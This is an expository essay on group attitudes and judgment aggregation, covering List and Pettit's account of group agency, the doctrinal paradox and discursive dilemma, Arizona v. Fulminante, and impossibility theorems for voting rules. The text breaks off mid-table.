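# Group attitudes that no member holds, in human organizations and multi-agent AI systems

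## What it means for a group to hold an attitude

A group can decide something that none of its members favors. Suppose a small foundation can fund only projects that are original, feasible and cheap, and its three trustees vote on each test separately. Each trustee thinks a proposed project fails just one test, a different one in each case. The project therefore passes every test by two votes to one, and the foundation awards a grant that every trustee would have refused if deciding alone.

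People would naturally say that the foundation judged the project worthy of a grant. Philosophers call such a judgment an attitude, meaning a state, such as a belief, intention or goal, that has a proposition as its object. People also ascribe attitudes to juries, governments and financial markets, and social scientists do so when they model a firm or a state as a single actor with beliefs and preferences. But no trustee made the foundation's judgment, so either the foundation has a judgment of its own or the description is not literally true. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups do have attitudes of their own, while others reject this view. A similar question arises for systems in which many AI agents work together, since such a system might pursue a goal that none of the agents has. Both questions depend on what it takes to have a belief or a goal.

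### Agents, beliefs and goals

List and Pettit define agency in general before turning to groups. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarizes their book *Group Agency* (2011) as setting three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for agency. An agent has representational states (beliefs about how things are), motivational states (desires or preferences), and the capacity to process both and act on them. A cat meets these conditions. The foundation at least looks like a candidate, since it has files on the applicants, a statutory purpose, and a board and a bank account through which it acts.

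Functionalism is the view that a state counts as a belief or a desire because of the role it plays, whatever it consists of. This gives a reason to let a file stand in for a thought, though the two are not much alike. List, in *Three kinds of collective attitudes* (2014), defines an agent's beliefs as the states whose role is to represent features of its environment, and its desires as the states whose role is to specify how the environment is to be. Brain states fill these roles in a person, and some arrangement of members and procedures fills them in an organization, typically through a board or committee. List says that a group's belief belongs to the group as a whole, just as a person's belief belongs to the person and not to any particular set of neurons.

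The premise allows many things to count as agents. List grants that even a thermostat might count as a trivial one, since one could say that it has a belief and a desire about the temperature and acts by switching the heating. This doesn't trouble him, because his definition doesn't require consciousness or address moral standing. For the same reason, he sees no obstacle in principle to a sophisticated robot qualifying. Someone who thinks that only things with experiences can have beliefs will reject the premise and take all later talk of what a group believes as shorthand at best. Examples like the foundation can't persuade that person, because they are examples of group belief only for someone who already accepts the premise.

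List's account also excludes many collections of people, because it counts a collection as an agent only if its behavior makes sense, fairly systematically, as the pursuit of goals in light of beliefs. The people in a stampede all run the same way, but the best explanation is that each is reacting to the others, and positing a group mind adds nothing to it. Human beings fall for framing effects and ignore base rates without ceasing to be agents, and List does not hold groups to a higher standard. On his view, we presume that a human being is an agent and give up that presumption only after persistent and global irrationality, but anyone who claims that a group is an agent must make the case. One odd grant therefore tells us little about whether a foundation is an agent. Ten years of awards that fit its purpose, and that change when its information about applicants changes, would tell us more.

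An instrumental goal is one pursued because it helps to achieve another. A commuter who wants to be at work by nine also wants to catch the 8:10 bus, but if a neighbor offers her a lift, she stops caring about the bus. Her goal of catching it depends on both her aim and her belief about how to achieve it, and she drops the goal if she loses either. Organizations have instrumental goals in the same sense. A foundation that aims to fund good research may try to recruit more referees because its officers believe that referees spot good research. In an organization, however, people in different offices may hold the aim and the belief, whereas the commuter holds both herself.

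### Sums of members, and something else

The simplest theory is that a group believes what its members believe. Philosophers call this the summative view. Anthony Quinton gave the standard statement of it in a 1975 lecture, which List quotes. Quinton held that talk of a group's beliefs is "plainly metaphorical", and that to say the industrial working class is determined to resist anti-union laws is to say that all or most industrial workers are. No trustee thought that the project deserved a grant, so on this view the foundation didn't think so either, regardless of what it wrote to the applicant.

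On non-summative views, a group's attitude is not a sum of this kind, but these views agree on little else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* classes John Searle, Michael Bratman, Margaret Gilbert and Raimo Tuomela as non-summative. According to List, Searle holds that the attitude is in individual minds but has a special form, "we intend" instead of "I intend", while Gilbert holds that people who act together create a plural subject, which then has the intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* traces the main difficulty to the phrase "individuals as a group", because the attitude is supposed to belong to the people together, yet there seem to be only individual people to hold it.

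List points out that "the group believes it" can refer to at least three kinds of attitude, which he calls aggregate, common and corporate, and that Quinton is right about one of them.

An aggregate attitude summarizes members' attitudes by some rule. Under majority rule, the group believes whatever most members believe. If the rule is averaging, and three forecasters give rain a probability of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the group's probability is 0.4. The summary can also come from behavior. In the Iowa market on American presidential elections, traders buy a bet that pays one dollar if a given candidate wins. A trader who puts the chance at 60 percent and is neutral about risk will pay up to 60 cents, so an observer can read the going price as the market's degree of belief. There is no fact about what a group thinks in this sense until somebody picks the rule, which is why the political scientist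 William Riker denied that there is any will of the people apart from a voting procedure. Whoever took the poll is the first to use the result, and the group itself need not do anything with it.

None of the three forecasters believes 0.4. Arithmetic alone can therefore make a group's attitude differ from every member's, and even the summative view allows this. The foundation's judgment differs from the forecasters' average because the foundation pays out money based on that judgment.

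Members of a group have a common attitude when each of them holds it, believes that all the others hold it, believes that all the others believe that everyone else holds it, and so on. The higher levels affect whether people can coordinate. Suppose that two divisions of an army will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone, and their generals can communicate only by a messenger who may get lost. The sender of a message can't be sure that it arrived, and the sender of a confirmation can't be sure that the confirmation arrived, so no number of trips gives the generals a common belief that both will attack. Money also depends on beliefs about other people's beliefs, but in this case coordination succeeds. A banknote has its value because people believe that it has value and believe that others believe this too.

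List also describes a case that resembles a common attitude, in which everyone attributes a belief to everyone else but no one holds it. In the story of the emperor's new clothes, for example, all the courtiers see that the emperor is naked, but each thinks the others see clothes. A hated regime can survive this way because people act on what they think others believe. The evidence List cites from real populations is less extreme. One study suggested that in 1968 most white Americans grossly overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation, but this doesn't show that no one supported it.

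List and Pettit are most concerned with corporate attitudes, which belong to the group as an agent and guide what it does. Only a group that meets the conditions for agency can have them. List's examples of such groups include the United States Supreme Court, commercial companies and states. His example of a collection without corporate attitudes is the people who happen to be in Times Square at noon. He argues that a corporate attitude can't in general be a summary of the members' attitudes, because majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another (the discursive dilemma) and a group that contradicts itself can't act rationally. To stay consistent, a group must sometimes reject the majority view on one question to keep the majority views on others.

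If the trustee who thinks the project too expensive also comes to doubt its originality, two of the three will vote against originality and the foundation will refuse the grant. Its judgment will have reversed, even though every trustee thought the project undeserving both before and after the change. An aggregate attitude under majority rule could not reverse this way, because it changes only when a member's view of that same question changes.

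The disagreement between summative and non-summative views is partly about which groups one has in mind. Quinton's example, the working class, is plausibly a group whose attitudes are an aggregate of its members' attitudes. His account fits a court much less well, if a court can have corporate attitudes at all, which List and Pettit's critics dispute.

### Four claims, and the difference between endorsing and representing

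When people say that a group's attitude differs from its members' attitudes, they may mean any of the following:

1. Most members lack the attitude.
2. No member has it.
3. Every member rejects it.
4. Nothing in the group represents it.

Here, something represents a goal or a fact if it contains a state that stands for that goal or fact and can guide its behavior. "Nothing in the group" covers records and computer programs as well as people.

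The first claim is the weakest. List remarks that a state, through its intelligence services, can act on beliefs about matters most citizens have never considered. Presumably some analyst in the service holds the belief, so the example supports only the first claim. The average of the three forecasts supports the second. The third requires a case like the foundation's, in which all the trustees have considered whether the project deserves a grant and concluded that it does not.

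Assuming that the members are consistent, if every member rejects a judgment, then no member accepts it. If no member accepts it, then most do not. The third claim rules out the fourth, so the fourth is not a further step in this sequence. A trustee can't reject the judgment that the project deserves a grant without having it in mind, so whenever every member rejects an attitude, every member also represents what it is about.

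The fourth claim is hard to satisfy even when no member has an opinion. A factory's ordering program might keep three weeks of steel in stock. Somebody once chose that figure to protect production from late deliveries, but everyone who knew about it has since left. No current employee has heard of the figure, so none holds or rejects the goal of keeping three weeks of steel. But the program still contains the figure and orders by it. For the fourth claim to be true, the factory would have to keep its stock at three weeks, and restore it after every disturbance, with no such figure in any file, program or memory.

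All this depends on distinguishing between representing a group's judgment and endorsing it. Suppose the trustee who thinks the project is too expensive also serves as secretary, so she writes the foundation's letter to the applicant and instructs the bank. She relies on her knowledge of what the board decided to determine whom to write to and how much to pay, so she represents the board's judgment. She does not endorse it, because endorsing a judgment means accepting it as one's own, and she still thinks the project costs too much. If the board had voted the other way, she would have written the refusal just as carefully, and if a friend at another foundation asked her about the project, she would advise against it.

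The secretary shares the foundation's intention to pay the applicant, but she does not judge that the project deserves payment. A group can more easily hold a judgment that no member holds than an intention that no member holds, because it can do very little unless somebody in it intends to do something. Even so, no member has to intend the whole plan. List notes that a member may be committed only to a "sub-plan", and a bank clerk who makes the transfer may know nothing of the project.

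The secretary's case shows how a group can act on a judgment that no member accepts. The members know what the group has decided, and they act on that. But the award had effects because people represented it. If the trustees had all forgotten the vote and lost the minutes before the letter went out, no money would have moved. Examples of courts and committees whose members reject the group's verdict, however many there are, therefore don't show that a group of people or AI agents can pursue a goal that no part of it represents.

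## How a vote on reasons can produce a verdict every voter rejects

Suppose three judges hear a claim for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1993) used such a case in *The One and the Many* to show that a court's verdict can depend on which questions the judges vote on. The judges' opinions are as follows.

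| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

*An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) explains that Judge B finds no contract but thinks the defendant's conduct would have broken one. Without that explanation, B's answers look odd, since nobody can break a contract that never existed.

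All three judges apply the law correctly to the facts as they see them. Under a conclusion-based procedure, the court votes only on liability, and the defendant wins by two votes to one. Under a premise-based procedure, the court votes on the contract and on the breach, finds both by two votes to one, and concludes that the defendant is liable. Kornhauser and Sager call this clash between the procedures the doctrinal paradox, because legal doctrine ties the reasons to the verdict.

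Voting on the reasons rather than the verdict can help a plaintiff who must establish several things, and it cannot hurt. *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues* (Camps, Mora and Saumell, 2010) points out that a court that finds liability by the conclusion-based procedure would also find it by the premise-based one, because every judge who votes for liability accepts both reasons. The reverse does not hold, since the court in the table finds liability only by the premise-based procedure.

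When any one of several grounds is enough for a claim to succeed, voting on each ground can instead defeat a claim that most voters support. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, takes from Kornhauser and Sager a case in which an appellant should get a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the evidence ground, another accepts only the confession ground, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three favor a retrial, but each ground fails by two votes to one, so a court that votes on the grounds will refuse the retrial.

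### A verdict with no supporters

In the contract case, Judge C agrees with the court that the defendant is liable, but in Pettit's best-known example every voter rejects the group's verdict. The workers at an employee-owned company must decide whether to give up a pay raise and spend the money on protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worthwhile if the danger is serious, the safety measure is effective and each of them can bear the loss of pay.

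| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Pay sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three employees vote directly on the sacrifice, they all reject it. If the chair instead holds a vote on each reason and derives the decision from the results, the company adopts it, and all three lose their raise even though each would have voted against the sacrifice. The same thing happens when the foundation awards a grant against the judgment of all its trustees.

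### Why it takes three reasons

A majority vote on only two reasons can never produce a verdict that every voter rejects. Suppose that more than *n*/2 of *n* voters accept one reason and more than *n*/2 accept the other. If nobody accepted both, the two majorities together would contain more than *n* different people, which is impossible. At least one voter therefore accepts both reasons and, being consistent, accepts the conclusion. In the contract case, this means that if both reasons win a majority, at least one judge believes that the defendant is liable.

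With three reasons, any two majorities must still share a voter, but there may be no voter who belongs to all three. Suppose A and C think the danger is serious, B and C think the measure is effective, and A and B think the loss is bearable. Each pair of majorities shares one employee, but no employee belongs to all three.

Larger groups can reach the same result if they split into three camps, as equal as possible, each rejecting a different reason. This works whenever every camp is smaller than half the group, which is true for groups of three and groups of five or more. It fails with four voters. A majority of four is three, so a reason that passes has at most one opponent. Three such reasons have at most three opponents in total, so at least one voter accepts all three reasons and the verdict.

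Counting opponents also shows how a group can avoid a verdict that every voter rejects. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, considers a conclusion that requires all of *K* reasons. Suppose that the group accepts a reason only when more than a fraction 1 − 1/*K* of its *n* voters support it. Each accepted reason then has fewer than *n*/*K* opponents, so the *K* reasons together have fewer than *n*, and at least one voter opposes none of them. This threshold is a simple majority for two reasons, more than two-thirds for three, and more than 90 percent for ten. But a high threshold lets a few voters block a reason. Among three employees, "more than two-thirds" means all of them, so any one employee could stop the company from finding that the danger is serious.

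The overlap argument also explains why the judges' majorities can contradict one another even with only two reasons. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) proves that majority voting cannot produce a contradiction exactly when the rules linking the questions can be written as constraints on at most two answers each. If a rule forbids a pair of answers, majorities for both would share a voter who broke the rule. But the law of contract forbids a combination of three answers (a contract, a breach and no liability), and three majorities can produce that combination even though no judge holds it.

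### How often the conflict arises

Some arithmetic gives a sense of scale. Suppose that three voters each accept each of three reasons with probability 0.6, and that every vote is independent of every other. At least two of them accept a given reason with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648,

so all three reasons win a majority with probability 0.648³, or about 0.272. A single voter accepts all three reasons, and hence the conclusion, with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. The probability that at least two voters accept the conclusion is

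0.216³ + 3 × 0.216² × 0.784 ≈ 0.120.

Whenever a majority accepts the conclusion, each reason also has majority support. The chance that each reason has majority support but a majority rejects the conclusion is therefore 0.272 − 0.120 = 0.152, or about 15 percent.

Unanimous rejection is much rarer. Every voter must reject at least one reason, but no reason can be rejected by more than one voter, so each voter must reject exactly one reason, and each must reject a different one. There are six ways to match three voters with three reasons. Each has six acceptances and three rejections, so its probability is 0.6⁶ × 0.4³, or about 0.003. The total probability of unanimous rejection is therefore about 1.8 percent.

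In larger groups, the two procedures disagree more often, but unanimous rejection is rarer. With 101 independent voters, all three reasons win a majority about 94 percent of the time, while on average only about 22 voters accept the conclusion, so the two procedures nearly always disagree. But unanimous rejection practically never happens, because at least one voter is almost certain to accept all three reasons. If votes are roughly independent, a verdict that every voter rejects is therefore a risk mainly for small committees.

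Real votes are seldom independent, and how often the conflict arises depends on how they are correlated. Voters who hear the same evidence tend to agree. Suppose that, on each reason, the evidence has a 50 percent chance of making all three vote alike, and that otherwise they vote independently as before. Each voter still accepts each reason with probability 0.6, but the majority now accepts every reason and rejects the conclusion in under 5 percent of cases, and unanimous rejection falls to about 0.2 percent. One voter's answers on different reasons may also be correlated, as when a judge who sympathizes with the plaintiff finds for her on every point. If every voter accepts either all the reasons or none, the conflict disappears.

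Correlation can also make this outcome more likely. If each of three voters finds fault with exactly one of the three reasons, chosen at random, all three reject the conclusion, yet the majority accepts every reason in 6 cases out of 27, or 22 percent. If the voters are specialists who each find fault only within a separate field, the majority accepts every reason every time. A group that picks its members to watch for different problems, and then counts their votes on each problem equally, is therefore highly vulnerable to reaching a verdict that every member rejects.

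It is harder to say how often real committees face the conflict, partly because many never vote on reasons. Slavkovik remarks that outside the courts, people seem to prefer to talk until they reach a consensus.

### *Arizona v. Fulminante*

Judges sometimes publish their answers to each question, and in a few cases readers can reconstruct the whole table. One such case began when an Arizona jury convicted Oreste Fulminante of murdering his 11-year-old stepdaughter and the judge sentenced him to death. The evidence included his confession to a fellow prisoner, a paid FBI informant who had offered to protect him from other inmates if he told the truth. Arizona's highest court ordered a new trial without the confession, and the state appealed.

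In Arizona v. Fulminante (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court considered three questions: whether Fulminante's confession was coerced, whether courts may ever excuse the use of a coerced confession as a harmless error, and whether this error was harmless. An error is harmless if, beyond a reasonable doubt, it made no difference to the result. Fulminante should get a new trial if his confession was coerced and either courts may never excuse such an error or this one was harmful.

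| | Coercion? | Can such an error be excused? | Harmful here? | New trial, on own answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, Marshall, Blackmun, Stevens | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Scalia | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rehnquist, O'Connor | No | Yes | No | No |
| Souter | No | Yes | No position | No |
| Court | Yes, 5–4 | Yes, 5–4 | Yes, 5–3 | No, 5–4 |

The majority answers to the three questions required a new trial, although only four of the nine justices would have ordered one based on their own answers. Justice Kennedy believed the confession was not coerced, and on that view alone he would have let the conviction stand. But he wanted to give the Arizona court a clear mandate in a capital case, so he accepted "the holding of five Justices that the confession was coerced" and voted for a new trial, which the Court ordered by five votes to four. If he had voted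 for his own conclusion, the Court would have let the conviction stand by five votes to four.

The doctrinal paradox therefore occurs in real cases, and in this one a death sentence depended on it. But four justices supported the new trial without reservation, so the case does not show a court adopting a verdict that every judge rejects. One justice chose to defer to his colleagues on one question, much as Justice White had done in *Pennsylvania v. Union Gas* in 1989. The Court was not following a rule that reasons take priority.

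In *Fulminante*, Kennedy alone chose which procedure to use, but Kornhauser and Sager would prefer that judges make this choice together. They propose that a court facing the paradox hold a "metavote" on the procedure. The judges would first discuss questions such as whether the outcome or its rationale matters more, whether the issues are independent of one another, and how serious the consequences are.

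### From courts to groups in general

The underlying problem is older than the legal debate. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority can prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, even when every voter ranks the options consistently. Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, observes that Condorcet described the majority's choices as an inconsistent system of propositions, so the problem was already one of logical consistency. Grandi finds early versions of the judges' problem in work by Vacca, which he dates to 1922, and by the French mathematician Georges Guilbaud in 1952. Guilbaud wrote that with any logically connected questions "the rule of the majority may very well lead to a forbidden arrangement" (as translated in Camps and colleagues).

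Kornhauser and Sager came to the problem through the law. According to Mongin, the paradox first appears in a 1992 article by Kornhauser and becomes central only in the pair's joint article of 1993. Many later writers credit their 1986 article instead. Mongin adds that they devised the contract example because the real cases they studied were too complicated to look paradoxical.

Pettit renamed the problem the discursive dilemma. He argues that it isn't limited to courts, because prize committees, trusts and governing parties must also decide on the basis of agreed reasons. He also argues that it is not strictly a paradox but a hard choice between following the majority on every question and staying consistent. A committee could also stay consistent by keeping the majority's conclusion and giving up one of the reasons, a possibility that the legal literature had ignored.

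Mongin argues that renaming the doctrinal paradox the "discursive dilemma" also changed the problem being described. In the doctrinal paradox, two procedures give different results, whereas in the discursive dilemma the majority judgments contradict one another. One can state that contradiction without calling any proposition a reason or a conclusion. To get this generality, List and Pettit treat the legal doctrine as one more proposition on which the judges vote. Mongin doubts that this is faithful to the law, where a doctrine may be more like a rule or a command than a proposition. But he grants that the reformulation made a general theory possible, starting with List and Pettit's 2002 theorem on the limits of voting rules.

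One objection to Pettit is that most groups agree on what to do without agreeing why, and so have no shared reasons to vote on. Pettit accepts this but replies that past decisions become reasons for later ones. Suppose the employees vote in January that the danger is serious, in March that the safety measure is effective, and in May that they can all bear a smaller raise. When someone proposes the pay sacrifice in July, they must either adopt it or go back on an earlier vote, even if they never meant those votes as steps in an argument. Mongin reads Kornhauser and Sager as having begun with a version of this problem, in which a later judge must choose between following the outcomes of several earlier decisions and following their findings. Pettit holds that every group that keeps making decisions will eventually face such a choice. That is plausible for courts, which are supposed to respect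 precedent, but less so for an ordinary club, whose members can ignore what they decided before.

### When everyone agrees on the outcome

Majorities are often overruled in law and politics. Overruling everyone is harder to defend because it violates what economists call the Pareto principle, that a group should not choose one outcome if every member prefers another. Groups that decide by reasons can avoid this when a conclusion requires all of its reasons, by using the thresholds described above. But Nehring proves that they can't avoid it for many other kinds of decision.

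Suppose a literary prize goes to any novel that passes at least two of four tests, and three jurors vote on each test. All three think a certain novel passes the language test, and each thinks it passes one other test, a different one for each juror. Every juror would therefore award the prize. But if the majority decides each test, the novel passes only the language test and does not win the prize.

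The jury might try to fix this by letting a single vote establish a pass. But if each juror thinks a novel passes only one test, and again each picks a different one, the novel passes three tests and wins, even though all three jurors would have refused it. Requiring all three votes for a pass brings back the original problem.

Using different thresholds for different tests, or giving some jurors more weight, doesn't remove the conflict. Nehring shows that if the group decides each test by the votes on that test alone, the only rule that avoids the conflict is one that lets a single person decide every test. His general result covers any decision that depends on five or more reasons, provided that no single reason is necessary or sufficient and that meeting a further reason never counts against the conclusion.

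The case for letting unanimity win is that the company would otherwise adopt the pay sacrifice for the benefit of people who all think it is a mistake. And as Nehring points out, when the members know one another's opinions, the group has no further information that could justify overriding them.

However, the employees oppose the sacrifice for different reasons. Employee A opposes it because A thinks the safety measure won't work, and both of A's colleagues disagree. B's and C's objections also lose by two votes to one, so the company could not refuse the sacrifice on any ground that most of its members accept. This is a serious difficulty for a court, because judges owe the parties an explanation. If a majority finds for the plaintiff on each element of her case, a court that rules against her can't give a reason that most of its judges accept.

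Nehring thinks unanimity should prevail where the members share a self-interest in the outcome, but that it has much less force where they share a responsibility for it, as judges do toward the parties and the law. Pettit's employees bear both the cost and the danger themselves, so by this test they should probably keep their raise, although Pettit uses them to introduce groups that decide by following their judgments on the reasons. If the three were a safety committee acting for 300 other workers, the case for following those judgments would be stronger.

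Nehring notes that overruling the members' unanimous view of the outcome violates the Pareto principle only if they care about the outcome alone, and judges may also care about the precedents their findings set. Suppose a judge in a negligence case would deny damages only because she doubts that the defendant caused the injury. She might still prefer that the court award damages rather than hold that the defendant had no duty of care.

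## Why no simple voting rule removes the conflict

Replacing majority rule with a stricter rule, such as a two-thirds rule, does not remove the conflict. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) proves this for any rule that settles each question by the votes on that question and treats all voters and all questions alike. Under any such rule, some possible set of votes gives the group inconsistent or incomplete answers, even when every voter is perfectly logical.

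### The theorem

Suppose *n* ≥ 2 members judge a list of propositions that includes *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" (*p* ∧ *q*) and its denial, ¬(*p* ∧ *q*). Let Φᵢ be the set of propositions that member *i* accepts. A voting rule *F* turns the members' sets into a set for the group, Φ = *F*(Φ₁, …, Φₙ). List and Pettit consider six properties one might want such a rule to have.

| Condition | In plain words | In symbols |
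|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule works for every combination of opinions that logical members might hold. | *F* gives a result whenever every Φᵢ is complete, consistent and deductively closed. |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference who casts which votes. | *F*(Φ₁, …, Φₙ) = *F*(Φσ(1), …, Φσ(n)) for every reordering σ of the members. |
| Systematicity | Whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on who accepts it, and in the same way for every proposition. | For a single function *f*, φ ∈ Φ exactly when *f*(δ₁(φ), …, δₙ(φ)) = 1, where δᵢ(φ) is 1 if member *i* accepts φ and 0 otherwise. |
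| Completeness | The group accepts each proposition or its denial. | For every φ on the list, φ ∈ Φ or ¬φ ∈ Φ. |
| Consistency | The group never accepts both. | For no φ are φ and ¬φ both in Φ. |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts whatever follows from its judgments. | If Φ entails a listed φ, then φ ∈ Φ. |

The theorem is that no rule has all six. A proof for three voters needs only one set of votes, which has the same pattern as the contract case.

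| | *p* | *q* | *p* ∧ *q* | ¬(*p* ∧ *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Voter B | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Voter C | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Supporters | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Anonymity and systematicity together require that only the number of supporters matters and that the same number has the same effect in every column. So if two supporters are enough for the group to accept one proposition, they are enough for all of them.

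Suppose two members' votes are enough for the group to accept a proposition. The group then accepts *p*, *q* and ¬(*p* ∧ *q*). But *p* ∧ *q* follows from *p* and *q*, so by deductive closure the group also accepts *p* ∧ *q*, which contradicts ¬(*p* ∧ *q*).

Suppose instead that two are not enough. The group then accepts none of *p*, *q* and ¬(*p* ∧ *q*). Since it does not accept ¬(*p* ∧ *q*), it must accept *p* ∧ *q* by completeness. But *p* follows from *p* ∧ *q*, so the group must also accept *p*, which is again a contradiction.

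The proof extends to any larger odd number of voters by adding them in pairs, with one of each pair accepting both *p* and *q* and the other rejecting both. Each pair adds one supporter to every column. With an even number of voters, a tie is enough for the proof. If half the group accepts *p* ∧ *q* and half rejects it, the proposition and its denial have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither.

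The proof doesn't assume majority voting, so it also covers two-thirds rules, unanimity rules and even rules that favor minorities. But it shows only that some combinations of votes produce the conflict, and a committee might go for years without casting them. It also doesn't show that any group holds a judgment that none of its members holds, because that depends on which condition the group gives up.

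### Ways out that leave every judgment with a supporter

A group can do without universal domain if its members' opinions line up. Suppose five councillors sit in order from most to least willing to spend money. The first four think the town bridge needs repair, but only the first two think the town can afford it, so only those two accept both claims. For each proposition, everyone who accepts it sits to one side of everyone who rejects it, a pattern that List and Pettit call unidimensional alignment. In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) proved that the conflict cannot arise among members who are aligned in this way. If the number of members is odd, the middle member is always in the majority, so the group's opinions match that member's. Here the group agrees with the third councillor that the bridge needs repair and that the town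 can't afford it.

A group can't align its members' views just by deciding to. List and Pettit suggest that discussion might bring those views closer together, but they also cite Cass Sunstein's work on group polarization as a reason to doubt this.

A group that puts one person in charge gives up anonymity. Its judgments are then consistent because they are all hers, and it holds no attitude that she does not. The milder change of giving some members extra votes doesn't remove the conflict. Call a set of members decisive if the group accepts a proposition whenever exactly those members accept it. By systematicity, the same sets are decisive for every proposition. If two sets are decisive, so is their overlap. When only the members of the first set accept *p* and only the members of the second accept *q*, the group must accept *p* ∧ *q*, which only the members in both sets accept. For any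 set of members, either that set or the rest of the group is decisive, because the group must accept a proposition or its denial.

The smallest decisive set can't be empty. If propositions with no supporters passed, then whenever everyone accepted *p* and rejected *q*, the group would accept both *p* ∧ *q* and ¬*p*. If the set had two or more members, none of them would be decisive alone, or there would be a smaller decisive set. So for any one member, everyone else in the group would be decisive together. The overlap between everyone else and the original set would also be decisive, but this overlap is the original set without her, and no decisive set can be smaller than the original. The smallest decisive set is therefore a single person, and the group always agrees with her.

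List and Pettit think it is more realistic to let a chair or a board of directors settle conflicts only when they arise, subject to appeal. This breaks both systematicity and anonymity, but it does allow a group judgment that no member holds. If the employees deciding on the pay sacrifice had such a chair, she could approve it by following the majority on each reason, even if she opposed the sacrifice herself.

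Completeness is the condition to drop if the group can leave some questions open. Under a unanimity rule, everyone shares every group judgment. A lower threshold can also work, for the same reason that Nehring's thresholds do. With *k* propositions, counting a proposition and its denial as one, requiring more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes guarantees that at least one member accepts everything the group accepts and all that follows from it. In the contract case *k* is three, so a finding needs the votes of all three judges, and the court makes no findings. List and Pettit warn that in most situations such a group could not get anything done.

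If the group gave up deductive closure, it could keep the majority view on every question without accepting what those views jointly imply. The employees' company would accept all three reasons for the pay sacrifice and still turn down the sacrifice, and it could not explain that decision by naming a reason it had rejected.

Porello (2017), in *Logics for Modelling Collective Attitudes*, tries to defend that position by changing the logic. He uses linear logic, which has two kinds of "and". To accept "contract and breach" in one sense, a court needs a majority for each part, and the two majorities may consist of different judges. In the other sense, it needs a single majority that accepts both parts. The court can therefore accept "contract and breach" in one sense and reject it in the other without contradicting itself. The judges would still have to decide which "and" applies in contract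 law.

### Ways out that allow a judgment with no supporters

Suppose the employees' company gives up consistency and accepts every majority view, along with everything that follows from those views. It then accepts the pay sacrifice, because the sacrifice follows from the reasons the majorities accept, and also rejects it, because all the employees do. The company accepts a sacrifice that none of its members accepts, but it can't act on that judgment because it also holds the opposite one.

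That leaves systematicity, which List and Pettit admit is more controversial than universal domain or anonymity. Alexander and Morley (2021) go further in *Accounting for groups*, arguing that List and Pettit's conditions do not naturally describe how groups form judgments.

Systematicity has two parts, neutrality and independence, which *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2012) defines separately. Neutrality requires that two propositions with the same supporters get the same result. Independence requires that the result for a proposition depend only on who supports it.

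A court could give up only neutrality by presuming the negative. It would find a contract, a breach or both only if all the judges agreed, and would otherwise find the opposite. At least one judge would then support each finding. But for three judges whose votes count equally, and whose unanimous opinions bind the court, this is the only rule that keeps independence and the remaining conditions. Suppose everyone finds a contract and some judges find a breach. The judges who find a breach also find both, so a given number of votes must have the same effect on "breach" as on "both", and by the same reasoning on "contract". In the contract case, two judges find a contract, two find a breach and one finds both, so one vote must have the same effect as two. If instead one judge finds only a contract, another only a breach and the third neither, nobody finds both, so one vote must also have the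 same effect as none. A finding with no votes fails, so a finding with one or two votes must fail too.

Any group that wants a less cautious rule must therefore let votes on one proposition affect its judgment on another. List and Pettit call the usual way to do this the priority strategy. The group picks some logically independent propositions, takes a majority vote on each, and accepts whatever follows logically from the results. The premise-based procedure is an example, and it leads the company to adopt the pay sacrifice that every employee rejects.

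Members may disagree about which propositions should have priority. An employee may be surer that the sacrifice is a bad idea than of any opinion about electrical wiring, and so reason from the verdict back to the premises. Members may also vote dishonestly. Employee A, who thinks the danger is serious but the measure useless, could block the sacrifice by voting that there is no serious danger, and either of A's colleagues could block it in a similar way. The group will therefore reach a verdict that every voter rejects only if the voters don't foresee it, or if they care about answering honestly. Endriss and colleagues prove that working out whether a member can gain by lying under the premise-based procedure is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method for all large cases, but this does little to protect a group of three.

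Slavkovik remarks that impossibility theorems of this sort leave groups with too many usable rules. For example, a group could choose the consistent set of judgments with the fewest total disagreements with its members, counted across all questions. Adopting the pay sacrifice would mean two disagreements with each employee, or six in all. Adopting employee A's opinions would mean none with A and two with each of the others, or four in all. Adopting B's or C's opinions would also mean four. The company would therefore keep the raise, though it would need a way to choose among the three employees' sets of opinions.

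Even this rule can produce a result that every member rejects. Suppose a prize goes to any novel that passes at least three of eleven tests. Five jurors pass a novel on language, and each also passes it on two other tests on which the other four fail it, so all five would award the prize. If the jury passes the novel on language alone and refuses the prize, it disagrees with each juror on two tests and on the prize, or 15 times in all. To award the prize, it would have to pass the novel on at least two more tests, each against the votes of four jurors, and the total would be at least 16, so the rule refuses the prize.

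### Taking questions in order

A group can also give priority to the questions it settles first. It takes questions one at a time, accepts whatever its earlier judgments imply, and holds a majority vote only on questions they leave open. Suppose the three members of a village council have these opinions about a river and a bridge.

| | The river will flood (*p*) | If it floods, the bridge will collapse (if *p* then *q*) | The bridge will collapse (*q*) |
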